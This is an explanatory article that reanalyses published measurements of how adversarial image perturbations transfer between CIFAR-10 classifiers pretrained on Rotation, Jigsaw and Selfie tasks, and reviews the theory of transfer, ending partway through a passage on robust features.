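# Transfer of adversarial examples between models fine-tuned from different self-supervised tasks

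## Pretext tasks, fine-tuning and transferred attacks

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed very slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one model also fools another that the attacker never examined. Many image classifiers start from a network first trained on unlabelled images through a pretext task, an artificial exercise whose answers come from the images themselves, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated. Engineers then fine-tune the network by training it further on labelled images. Two classifiers can therefore be fine-tuned on the same task and labels after starting from different pretext tasks, and researchers have measured how often an attack made on one works on the other. Transfer matters in practice because it lets attackers target models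 they cannot access, and it may also be evidence about whether two models rely on the same patterns.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, pretrained networks on different pretext tasks with the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, without using the labels. Given a test photo of a frog turned on its side, a rotation network outputs "90 degrees", while a jigsaw network given the same photo in shuffled tiles outputs the number of the shuffle. Neither has an output for "frog" yet. The researchers then copied the pretrained weights into the first three blocks of a ResNet-50v2 (a 50-layer convolutional network), gave the rest random starting weights, and trained the whole network on the ten labels. Suppose both classifiers now label the frog correctly. An attacker computes which tiny pixel changes most increase the error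 of the rotation-pretrained classifier and applies them until its output changes to, say, "deer". The attacker then feeds the same altered photo to the jigsaw-pretrained classifier. If that output is also wrong, the attack has transferred. The rotation-pretrained classifier is the source model (also called the surrogate or proxy model), and the jigsaw-pretrained one is the target model.

### What the pretext tasks make a network predict

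Rotation is the simplest of these tasks. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained a network to predict which rotation had been applied. They argue that a network cannot do this well without locating the object, recognising its type and relating its pose to how such objects usually appear in photographs. The network's attention maps are consistent with this, showing strong activity on eyes, noses, tails and heads. The deepest layers, however, become specific to predicting rotation. In one four-block network, a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 89.06% accuracy when built on the second block's features but only 61.73% when built on the fourth's.

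In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, Noroozi and Favaro (2016) cut a square crop into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the nine tiles. They used a fixed list of 1,000 of the 362,880 possible orders and trained a network to predict which one had been applied. Much of their paper concerns shortcuts that let a network solve the puzzle without recognising anything, such as continuing an edge across a tile border, comparing brightness, or exploiting the colour fringes that lenses leave. To prevent these shortcuts, they put random gaps between tiles, jittered the colour channels and showed each image in many different shuffles. The name of a pretext task therefore does not determine which features a network learns, and two jigsaw networks, one trained with these precautions and one without, may rely on different patterns.

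*Selfie* (Trinh, Luong and Le, 2019) introduced a pretext task, also called Selfie, that hides some patches of an image and makes the network choose which hidden patch belongs in a given place. The wrong candidates come from the same image, which keeps the choice hard. The network condenses the visible patches into one vector, adds a code for the empty position, and compares the result with each candidate's vector by a dot product. Trinh and colleagues compare the task to a jigsaw puzzle with a few pieces missing. Selfie and Jigsaw are therefore more similar to each other than either is to Rotation. If the pretext task determined how well attacks transfer, one would expect them to transfer better between Selfie and Jigsaw models than between either of them and a Rotation model.

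Newer methods mostly compare whole views of an image or reconstruct missing parts. SimCLR is a standard example of contrastive learning, which pulls related inputs together and pushes unrelated ones apart. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, take a batch of $N$ images and make two altered views of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. For every view, the network has to pick out its partner from the other $2N-1$. The loss for a matching pair $(i,j)$ is

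$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $z_i$ is the network's output vector for view $i$, sim is cosine similarity, $k$ runs over all the other views, and $\tau$ is a temperature that sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from far ones. Shortcuts turn up here as well. Two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colour histograms, so a network could match them by colour alone, which is why the colour distortion matters so much.

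Masked autoencoding (MAE) returns to predicting pixels. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) use a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of square patches. They remove 75% of the patches at random, run the encoder on the rest, and have a small decoder predict the missing pixel values. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. They discard the decoder after pretraining.

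DINO uses self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which a "student" and a "teacher" network receive different crops of one image, and gradient descent moves the student's output distribution towards the teacher's. The teacher gets no gradient, and its weights follow a moving average, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, where $\theta_s$ are the student's weights and $\lambda$ rises from 0.996 to 1 during training. Centring and sharpening the teacher's output prevent the two networks from collapsing to the same answer for every image. The resulting features differ measurably from those learned with labels. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that the overlap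 between attention maps and true object outlines is 45.9 for a DINO-trained ViT and 27.3 for a ViT trained with labels on the same data.

Diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise, also contain features that a classifier can reuse. CLIP is a borderline case of self-supervision because it learns to match images with their captions, so its training signal comes partly from text that people wrote.

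### Full fine-tuning and linear probing

All of these methods produce a backbone, the pretrained part of the network that turns an image into features. There are two common ways to build a classifier from it. Full fine-tuning trains every weight in the network on the labelled task. Linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only a linear classifier on top.

The choice between full fine-tuning and linear probing can change the result of a comparison. The large MAE model of He and colleagues reached 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet (a standard set of 1.3 million labelled photographs) with full fine-tuning and 73.5% with linear probing. Deepening the decoder used in pretraining from one block to eight raised the probing score from 65.5% to 73.5% but barely changed the fine-tuned score. They call the two kinds of result largely uncorrelated. Full fine-tuning also alters the pretrained features.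 *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compared the two methods on ten data sets. On average, full fine-tuning scored 2% higher than probing on data like the training set and 7% lower on data that differed from it. The paper's explanation is that the lower layers change while the new classifier on top is still learning, which distorts the pretrained features.

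Linear probing leaves the backbone as the pretext task trained it, so an attack that transfers between two linear probes is fairly direct evidence about pretext features. Consistent with this, *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that a backbone's vulnerability on ImageNet correlates strongly with the vulnerability of linear probes built from it for other data sets. Full fine-tuning trains both backbones on the same labels, so a weakness they share could come from fine-tuning.

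Partial fine-tuning falls between training only a linear classifier and fine-tuning the whole network, but researchers use the term differently. Chen, Liu et al. freeze the pretrained blocks and train the rest of the ResNet, which is much more than a linear classifier. He et al. use the term for training the last few layers of a pretrained backbone.

### How an attack and its defence work

Let $x$ be an image with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $y$ be its correct class. An adversarial example under an $\ell_\infty$ limit is a valid image $x'$ that the model misclassifies and in which no colour value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. A common limit is $\epsilon = 8/255$, or eight levels on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, also require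 that the model classified the original correctly, since otherwise the attack did not cause the error.

The standard way to find such an image is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual yardstick. Each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

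Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $L$ is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows how the loss responds to each pixel value. The function sgn keeps only its sign, so every value moves up or down by the same step size $\alpha$. $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ brings any value that has strayed past the limit back to it. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested their models with 20 steps of $2/255$. Unchecked, such steps could move a pixel value by 40 levels, and the projection holds it to eight. (Their paper prints the limit as 8/225, evidently a slip for 8/255.)

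Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD up to 100,000 times from random points around the same image. The final losses were nearly equal, but the end points were far apart and almost at right angles to one another. So one image has many adversarial versions for a single model, and a failed transfer shows only that the versions tried do not work on the target model.

A white-box attack uses the target's own weights and gradients. A transferred attack uses the source's gradients instead. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines transfer as when an input $x'$ that fools the source also fools the target. Transferred attacks are usually weaker. Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack they tried and 64% under transferred ones.

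PGD can fail if its step size or loss is poorly suited to the model, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack to address this problem. It contains two versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses, the white-box attack FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. They propose it as a minimum test for any new defence. In tests on more than 50 published models, it gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one or two.

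The main defence is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues write as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on these altered images, with the loss averaged over the data distribution $D$. In practice, a few PGD steps approximate the exact maximum. The formula doesn't require human labels, and Chen, Liu and colleagues also applied it during pretraining, with the pretext task's loss in place of $L$.

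### Three situations that papers often mix

A claim that attacks transfer between self-supervised models can refer to quite different experiments.

In some studies, the source and target models share a backbone and differ only in their fine-tuning. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 classifiers from 21 families of public backbones and ran about 20,000 transfer comparisons. They also attacked the backbone alone, pushing an image's features away from their original values without using labels, and found this nearly as effective as a white-box attack on the finished classifier. Each attack went from one model to another built on the same backbone, so the study is not a comparison of pretext tasks, although its backbones include colourisation, jigsaw, rotation, SimCLR and DINO. The two models began with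 identical weights, so high transfer between them is about what one would expect.

Other experiments vary the pretext task and hold the architecture fixed, as with Chen, Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers. For larger images, *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) uses DINO, MAE and label-trained versions of the same model, ViT-B/16, all pretrained on ImageNet. Fixing the architecture is the most direct way to study what the pretext task contributes, but the image augmentations still change along with the task. DINO's include colour jitter and blur, while MAE's involve little beyond cropping.

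The least controlled comparisons also change the architecture or the pretraining data. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) covers 18 pretrained models, some of which match in both respects. Its DINO, iBOT, MAE and MSN models come as ViT-B/16 networks pretrained on ImageNet, whereas DINOv2 was pretrained on a much larger set of 142 million images and uses patches 14 pixels wide instead of 16. An attack on MAE could therefore fail against DINOv2 for reasons other than the pretext task.

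Even if the altered frog image fools both classifiers in the closest comparison available, with the same architecture, images and labels, rotation and jigsaw pretraining may not have led to the same features. The shared failure could also come from the fine-tuning, which was the same for both networks, or from a blurry original picture that either network was already close to misclassifying.

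## Measured transfer among models pretrained on Selfie, Rotation and Jigsaw

Chen and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images to measure what the frog photograph illustrates with one. They took three classifiers, one pretrained on each of Selfie, Rotation and Jigsaw, and tested the attacks made on each classifier against all three. The experiment is early and small, but it is a good place to start because the images, labels and final architecture were the same throughout.

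Each classifier went through adversarial training twice, first on its pretext task and then during full fine-tuning on the ten labels. Training attacks took 10 PGD steps, half as many as the test attacks. All three models used the same fine-tuning schedule, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 30 and 50. The researchers chose models by clean accuracy, and the ones they kept had trained for 50, 46 and 48 epochs. Their Jigsaw task was probably much easier than the original, because Chen and colleagues' published code sets 31 classes, whereas Noroozi and Favaro used 1,000 tile orders.

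### The transfer table

The researchers ran PGD against one classifier to alter every test image, then gave the altered images to all three classifiers and counted the wrong answers. Each figure below is the percentage of the 10,000 images that a classifier got wrong.

| Attack made on | Selfie model as target | Rotation model as target | Jigsaw model as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie model | 48.95 | 38.92 | 38.96 |
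| Rotation model | 37.75 | 49.60 | 39.56 |
| Jigsaw model | 36.65 | 38.12 | 51.17 |

The diagonal holds the white-box attacks, which leave each classifier wrong about half the time. Attacks made on a different classifier produce error rates 11 or 12 points lower than the white-box attack on the same target. The error rates for all six transferred attacks are between 36% and 40%, which on a quick reading suggests that nearly four attacks in ten transfer.

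That reading is too high because the success rate includes images that the target model misclassifies without any attack. Chen and colleagues divide the number of successful adversarial examples by all 10,000 test images, and they set the diagonal equal to one minus robust accuracy. The Rotation model has a clean accuracy of 85.66%, so an attack that changed no pixels would have a 14.34% success rate against it.

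### From raw to net transfer

The figures in the table are raw transfer rates: the share of all test inputs that the target gets wrong under transferred attack. The more informative quantity is the net transfer rate, the share of inputs the target classified correctly when clean that it gets wrong under transferred attack. Write $R$ for the raw rate and $E$ for the target's clean error. If every clean mistake stays a mistake under attack, then

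$$\text{net rate} = \frac{R - E}{1 - E}$$

The Rotation model misclassifies 1,434 of the 10,000 clean images. On adversarial examples made against the Selfie model, it misclassifies 3,892, which raises its error rate by 24.6 percentage points. If those include all 1,434 earlier mistakes, the transferred attack caused 2,458 new ones, or 28.7% of the 8,566 images the model first classified correctly. Under the same assumption, the white-box attack on the Rotation model leaves 4,960 images misclassified, of which 3,526 are new mistakes, or 41.2% of those first classified correctly.

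The assumption that clean mistakes remain mistakes under attack is reasonable, because PGD pushes an image away from its correct class. But a change designed for one model can occasionally correct another model's mistake. The attack would then have caused more new mistakes than the subtraction gives, so the formula can only understate the net rate. The effect is probably small. If the attack corrected 5% of the Rotation model's clean mistakes, the net rate would rise from 28.7% to 29.5%.

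*TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by using only images that the source and the target both classify correctly, and dividing the number of altered images that fool the target by the number that fool the source. Chen and colleagues' totals are not enough to compute that ratio, because it depends on which images each model gets right.

The paper reports two different pairs of clean and robust accuracies for the Jigsaw model. One table gives 84.50% and 49.61%, and another gives 83.74% and 48.83%. Only the second pair matches the transfer table, where the white-box attack on the Jigsaw model scores 51.17%, which is 100 minus 48.83. The right clean error is therefore 16.26%, though using the other figure would change the Jigsaw net rates by less than a point. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. If the two pairs come from two training runs, then two Jigsaw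 models can differ by about 0.8 points in both accuracies for reasons unrelated to the pretext task.

The same calculation for all nine cells gives these net rates, in per cent:

| Attack made on | Selfie model as target | Rotation model as target | Jigsaw model as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie model | 40.7 | 28.7 | 27.1 |
| Rotation model | 27.6 | 41.2 | 27.8 |
| Jigsaw model | 26.4 | 27.8 | 41.7 |

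A transferred attack fools a target on a little over a quarter of the images it would otherwise get right. Across the six cross-task pairs, transferred attacks add 65% to 70% as much error as white-box attacks do. For the Rotation model, attacks from Selfie add 24.6 percentage points of error, compared with 35.3 for the white-box attack, or 70%. Dividing the raw error rates instead (38.92 by 49.60) would inflate this to 78%, because both include the model's mistakes on clean images.

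These percentages depend on the strength of the white-box attack, and 20-step PGD is not the strongest available. Chen and colleagues reported 54.64% robust accuracy under PGD for the three-model ensemble from the same paper, but the RobustBench leaderboard lists it at 51.56% under AutoAttack. If a better attack also added three points to the white-box score against the Rotation model without changing the transferred score, the surviving share would drop from 70% to 64%.

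### Two patterns that mostly disappear

Chen and colleagues point out that attacks made on the Jigsaw model lose more of their success than the others when transferred to a new target. They take this as a sign that Selfie and Rotation pretraining give better robustness. The average loss in raw success rate is 13.8 points for attacks made on Jigsaw, 10.9 for Rotation and 10.0 for Selfie. But these differences mainly reflect clean accuracy. The Jigsaw model makes the most clean mistakes, which raise the success rate of attacks on that model but no longer count when the same attacks are tried on a more accurate target. After subtracting each target's clean error, the average losses are nearly equal, at 11.7 points for Jigsaw, 11.7 for Rotation and 11.3 for Selfie. In net rates, Jigsaw still loses the most, 14.6 points against 13.4 for Rotation and 12.8 for Selfie, but its gap to Selfie is half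 what it was in raw rates.

Attacks transfer least between the Selfie and Jigsaw models, although the similarity of those two tasks would suggest that they transfer best. The net rates in those two directions are 27.1% and 26.4%, while the four directions that involve Rotation range from 27.6% to 28.7%. This difference is weak evidence, because with 10,000 test images each rate has a standard error of about half a point from the choice of images alone, and retraining the models would add more variation. Still, the table gives no evidence that more closely related pretext tasks share more weaknesses.

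### Which images fool each target

Attacks made on the Selfie model fool the Rotation model on 38.92% of images and the Jigsaw model on 38.96%, but these may not be the same images. Chen and colleagues compared the two sets in a Venn diagram. In the copy of the paper that preserves the diagram's numbers, the parts that do not overlap are 14.09% and 14.00%. They describe this as at least 14% of the transferred examples being unshared.

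They do not say what the percentages are percentages of, but the transfer table narrows it down. They cannot be shares of all 10,000 images, because the two unshared parts would then differ by nine images, while the two totals, 3,892 and 3,896, differ by only four. The numbers fit exactly if each one is a share of that target's own failures: 545 of 3,892 for Rotation and 549 of 3,896 for Jigsaw. In that case 3,347 images fool both models, or about 86% of each model's failures. (Treating them as shares of all the images that fool either model misses by a hundredth of a percentage point and would put the overlap nearer 84%.)

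The two models have most of their failures in common. Only 14% of each model's failures are its own. If the models failed independently, that share would be 61%, and about 1,500 images would fool both. Full independence is an unrealistic baseline, though, since some photographs are hard for any classifier.

Clean mistakes affect this comparison too. Some of the 3,347 shared failures are surely images that both models misclassify without any attack, so the overlap in mistakes caused by the attack may be lower than 86%. The number of new mistakes limits how much lower it can be. The attack caused 2,458 on the Rotation model and 2,270 on the Jigsaw model. Even if every unshared failure were a new mistake, the Jigsaw model would correctly classify only 22% of the images the Rotation model newly gets wrong, and the Rotation model only 24% of those the Jigsaw model newly gets wrong. So at least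 three quarters of the images that either model newly gets wrong are also misclassified by the other.

The diagram covers only attacks made on the Selfie model. The paper has no matching diagram for attacks made on the Rotation or Jigsaw models.

### Pretext task or random seed?

Chen and colleagues interpret the unshared failures as evidence that different pretext tasks lead to diverse adversarial vulnerability, which is why they combined the tasks in an ensemble. But any two separately trained networks differ somewhat, even with the same pretext task, because their starting weights and the order of their training images are random. A number called the seed fixes both. Attributing the 14% to the pretext task would require knowing how many failures are unshared between two Rotation models trained with different seeds. The main paper reports no such comparison for any of the three tasks. The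 training commands in the published code use a single seed, 22, for both Rotation and Jigsaw pretraining, which suggests one model per task.

*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) gives some idea of what the missing comparison might have shown, though only for unaltered images. It compares pairs of ResNet18 classifiers trained on the same CIFAR-10 images with the same settings but different seeds. Two such networks give different labels to about as many test images as either of them gets wrong. The paper proves that the two quantities are equal on average when the seeds' combined predictions are well calibrated, meaning neither overconfident nor underconfident. Chen and colleagues' models have clean errors near 15%, so if the rule holds for them, two models with the same pretext task and different seeds would disagree on roughly 15% of clean images. In the Venn diagram,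 exactly one of the two targets is wrong on 1,094 attacked images, or 10.9%. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because disagreement also includes images that both networks get wrong in different ways, and the rule may not hold for attacked images. Still, it would not be surprising if a change of seed alone produced an unshared portion of this size.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They attacked a ResNet50 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, then measured how far each successful attack moved the average prediction of four more copies that differed only in their seeds. A score of 0 means no movement, and 1 means as much movement as replacing the photo with an ordinary image from the attacker's target class. At the usual limit of 8/255, 36.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10, so they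 hardly affected the other copies. In Chen and colleagues' table, changing the pretext task removes 30% to 35% of the white-box effect. The two results may be close partly by luck, because the first measures movement in an average prediction and the second measures wrong labels.

Mądry and colleagues come closest to supplying the missing baseline. They adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in two sizes, a simple ResNet and a version ten times as wide, and attacked each with adversarial examples made on an independently trained copy. The wide network's accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 50.0% under a white-box attack and 64.2% under the attack from the copy. The simple network's accuracies were 79.4%, 47.1% and 57.7%, respectively. They also attacked each size with examples made on the other, and the wide network with examples made on a copy that was not adversarially trained. Their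 accuracies cover the whole test set, including images the network misclassifies without an attack, so the same subtraction applies.

| What differs between source and target | White-box net rate | Transferred net rate | Share of white-box effect that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only, wide network (Mądry and colleagues) | 42.7% | 26.5% | 62% |
| Seed only, simple network (Mądry and colleagues) | 40.7% | 27.3% | 67% |
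| Pretext task, six pairs (Chen and colleagues) | 40.7–41.7% | 26.4–28.7% | 65–70% |
| Network width, both directions (Mądry and colleagues) | 40.7–42.7% | 17.4–17.9% | 41–44% |
| Source without adversarial training, wide network (Mądry and colleagues) | 42.7% | 1.5% | 3% |

Attacks transfer between models pretrained on different pretext tasks about as well as between models trained from different seeds. The measured transfer is slightly higher across pretext tasks, but the two experiments differ too much for a gap of a few points to be meaningful. Mądry and colleagues used 7 PGD steps where Chen and colleagues used 20, their ResNets were of a different design, and they did no pretraining. These differences could easily hide a real effect of the pretext task, but I think the comparison fairly safely rules out a large one.

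A baseline borrowed from another experiment can also mislead, because transfer between seeds depends heavily on the network. Ravikumar and colleagues attacked ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with PGD and found that 89.9% of the images that fooled one ResNet18 also fooled another trained with a different seed, compared with 58.6% for VGG11, an older convolutional design. Determining how much of Chen and colleagues' 14% is due to the pretext task would require a second Selfie, Rotation or Jigsaw model, trained by their recipe with a different seed.

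The table is good evidence for the narrower claim that most of an attack's effect transfers between classifiers with different pretext tasks when they share labels, training images and adversarial fine-tuning. The shared fine-tuning may account for much of this transfer. In Mądry and colleagues' experiment, an attack made on a network without adversarial training added only 1.3 points to the error of an adversarially trained one, although the two had the same design, labels and training images.

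Full fine-tuning also shrinks the differences between pretext tasks. When Chen and colleagues kept the pretrained blocks frozen during adversarial fine-tuning, robust accuracy was 45.10% for Rotation, 37.65% for Selfie and 32.59% for Jigsaw. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the three models were within about two percentage points of one another. The transfer table covers only these fully fine-tuned models, and the main paper gives no transfer rates for the frozen versions, where a difference between pretext tasks would have been easier to see.

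## Why a perturbation made for one model fools another

An attacker who alters an image using the source model's gradients also changes the target model's output. How much it changes depends on whether the two models respond to the same pixels in the same direction. For example, suppose two linear classifiers each compute a weighted sum of three inputs, and a positive sum means the correct class. The source has weights (2, 1, 1) and the target has weights (2, −1, 1), so their weights differ only in the sign of the second.

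Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker may move each input by at most $\epsilon$. The source's weights are all positive, so the best attack on it lowers every input by $\epsilon$, which cuts its score by $4\epsilon$. On the target, the same change subtracts $2\epsilon$ through the first input and $\epsilon$ through the third but adds $\epsilon$ through the second, whose weight is negative, so the score falls by $2\epsilon$. A white-box attack on the target would raise the second input instead and cut the score by $4\epsilon$, so the transferred attack has half the effect.

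A transferred attack that lowers the target's score half as much as a white-box attack may or may not change the answer. Suppose the target gives an input a score of 0.1 and changes its answer once the score falls by that amount, called the margin. At $\epsilon = 0.03$, the transferred attack lowers the score by 0.06 and fails, while a white-box attack would lower it by 0.12 and succeed. At $\epsilon = 0.06$, the transferred attack lowers it by 0.12 and succeeds. If every test input had this margin, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.03 to 0.06 would raise the transfer rate from 0% to 100% with no change in either model.

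Real margins vary between inputs. If the target's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, the transferred attack at $\epsilon = 0.06$ flips the 30% of inputs that score below 0.12, and the white-box attack flips 60%. At $\epsilon = 0.15$, the transferred attack flips 75% and the white-box attack flips 100%. At 0.2, both flip everything. The share of the white-box effect that survives transfer therefore rises from half to all as $\epsilon$ grows from 0.06 to 0.2, although the weights stay the same. So the 65% to 70% that survived between Chen and colleagues' classifiers cannot be converted into a percentage of shared features.

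Margins can also make transfer asymmetric. An attack made on the target of the toy example cuts the source's score by $2\epsilon$ too, but if the source has a margin of 0.3 on the same input, a limit of 0.06 is far too small to change its prediction. Attacks then transfer from the source to the target but not back. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which tested 18 ImageNet models against one another, reports a similar asymmetry. Attacks made on VGG16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but those made on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG16. The Selfie, Rotation and Jigsaw classifiers have similar clean accuracies, and transfer among them is nearly symmetric.

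### Gradient size, alignment and smoothness

A deep network has no single set of weights from input to score, but close to a given image its loss gradient plays the same part. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use this to break the effect of a transferred attack into factors. Write $\ell$ for the target's loss on an image, $\hat\ell$ for the source's, and $\hat\delta$ for the perturbation that the attacker finds on the source. For a small perturbation, the target's loss rises by about $\hat\delta^\top \nabla\ell$. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, which caps the overall length of the perturbation, the attacker's best choice is a step of length $\epsilon$ along the source's gradient. The rise in the target's loss is then

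$$\Delta\ell = \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat\ell^\top\nabla\ell}{\lVert\nabla\hat\ell\rVert_2} = \epsilon\, S\, R, \qquad S = \lVert\nabla\ell\rVert_2, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla\hat\ell^\top\nabla\ell}{\lVert\nabla\hat\ell\rVert_2\,\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert_2}$$

$S$ is the length of the target's gradient and measures how vulnerable the target is to any attack. $R$ is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack has $R = 1$, so $R$ is the fraction of the white-box effect on the loss that remains after transfer.

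That interpretation of $R$ is exact only for $\ell_2$ attacks on a loss without curvature. In the toy example $R$ is 4/6, and an $\ell_2$ attack would keep two thirds of its effect. The $\ell_\infty$ attack kept only half, because it moves every input by the full $\epsilon$ whatever the size of the weight, and so loses more when the models have opposite signs on one modest weight. Most of the image experiments use $\ell_\infty$ limits, so for them the cosine is only a guide to how much of the effect transfers.

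The third factor, $V$, concerns only the source. Demontis and colleagues define it as the variance of the source's loss at the attacked point across retrainings on fresh samples from the same distribution. If $V$ is high, the attacker may have found a weakness specific to one training set, which a target trained on other data is unlikely to share.

Demontis and colleagues tested the three factors on handwritten eights and nines. They trained the source and target classifiers on separate sets of 5,900 images each, with a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each type of classifier. (Regularisation penalises complicated solutions.) Strongly regularised targets had smaller gradients and resisted attack better. Strongly regularised sources had lower $V$ and produced attacks that transferred better, even with only a fifth of the source training data. Alignment correlated with the ratio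 of transferred to white-box error across pairs of models. The main findings held on Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to a program but not remove any. Both tasks had only two classes and used small models, so the results are better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size in a 50-layer network.

Random forests, which classify by the votes of many decision trees, are an exception: they were easy to fool on digits but much harder to fool on malware. An $\ell_2$ attack on digits changes nearly every pixel slightly, which is enough to cross a threshold in most trees. For example, one tree checked whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The malware attack changes few features, so most trees are unaffected. How vulnerable a type of model appears can therefore depend on which perturbations the experimenter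 allows.

Alignment at the original image also has a more basic limit, because PGD takes many steps and the gradients can turn along the way. *TRS* (2021) brings this into the theory with a smoothness constant $\beta$, an upper limit on how fast a model's loss gradient changes from one input to another. A linear loss has $\beta = 0$. For a source $F$, a target $G$ and an attack that aims at a chosen wrong class under an $\ell_2$ limit, the paper proves that

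$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha) - (\eta_F+\eta_G) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha)+c_F(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\epsilon} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\epsilon}\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest chance that the attack fails on the source, $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are the clean error rates, and $\underline{S}$ is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients over all inputs and labels. The constants $c_F$ and $c_G$ are based on the change in loss between the original image and a successful attack, divided by the length of the gradient. The largest such value for the source gives $c_F$, and the smallest for the target gives $c_G$, after a curvature correction that grows with $\beta$. Only the last term involves both models, and it approaches zero as the gradients align.

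The matching upper bound holds when its denominator is positive:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on clean data, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's class on a clean input, $B$ is the maximum gradient length, and $\overline{S}$ is the highest cosine. The idea behind the proof is that one perturbation cannot follow two gradients that point in different directions, so it must be a poor attack on at least one of the models.

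Neither formula gives a usable transfer rate for a real network. Any attack that fools one of two identical models also fools the other, but the lower bound for such a pair is never above zero when $c_G+\epsilon$ is positive, because it subtracts a maximum from a minimum of nearly the same quantity. The upper bound is more informative, because it shows how little gradient alignment does by itself. If the gradients go from parallel to perpendicular everywhere, the factor that multiplies $\epsilon B$ falls only from 2 to 1.71.

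The experiments in *TRS* are consistent with this. An ensemble trained towards perpendicular gradients, but without a smoothness penalty, had 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack with $\epsilon = 0.01$. Adding the penalty raised this to 50.5%. The attack was white-box and targeted the whole ensemble, so these results are only indirect evidence about transfer. GAL, an earlier ensemble method, provides more direct evidence. It also penalised gradient similarity, but attacks still transferred readily among its members.

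An attacker can also use more than one direction. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated that the adversarial examples around an input span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant fraction of it. Many perturbations can therefore fool both models even when the angle between the models' gradients is wide. Low gradient alignment at the starting image suggests weaker transfer but does not rule it out.

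### Patterns that predict the label

Gradient alignment describes transfer without explaining why two separately trained networks should have aligned gradients in the first place. The best-known explanation is that both have learned the same fragile patterns from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set it out for two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is $\rho$-useful if it correlates with the label, and $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ from the set $\Delta(x)$:

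$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

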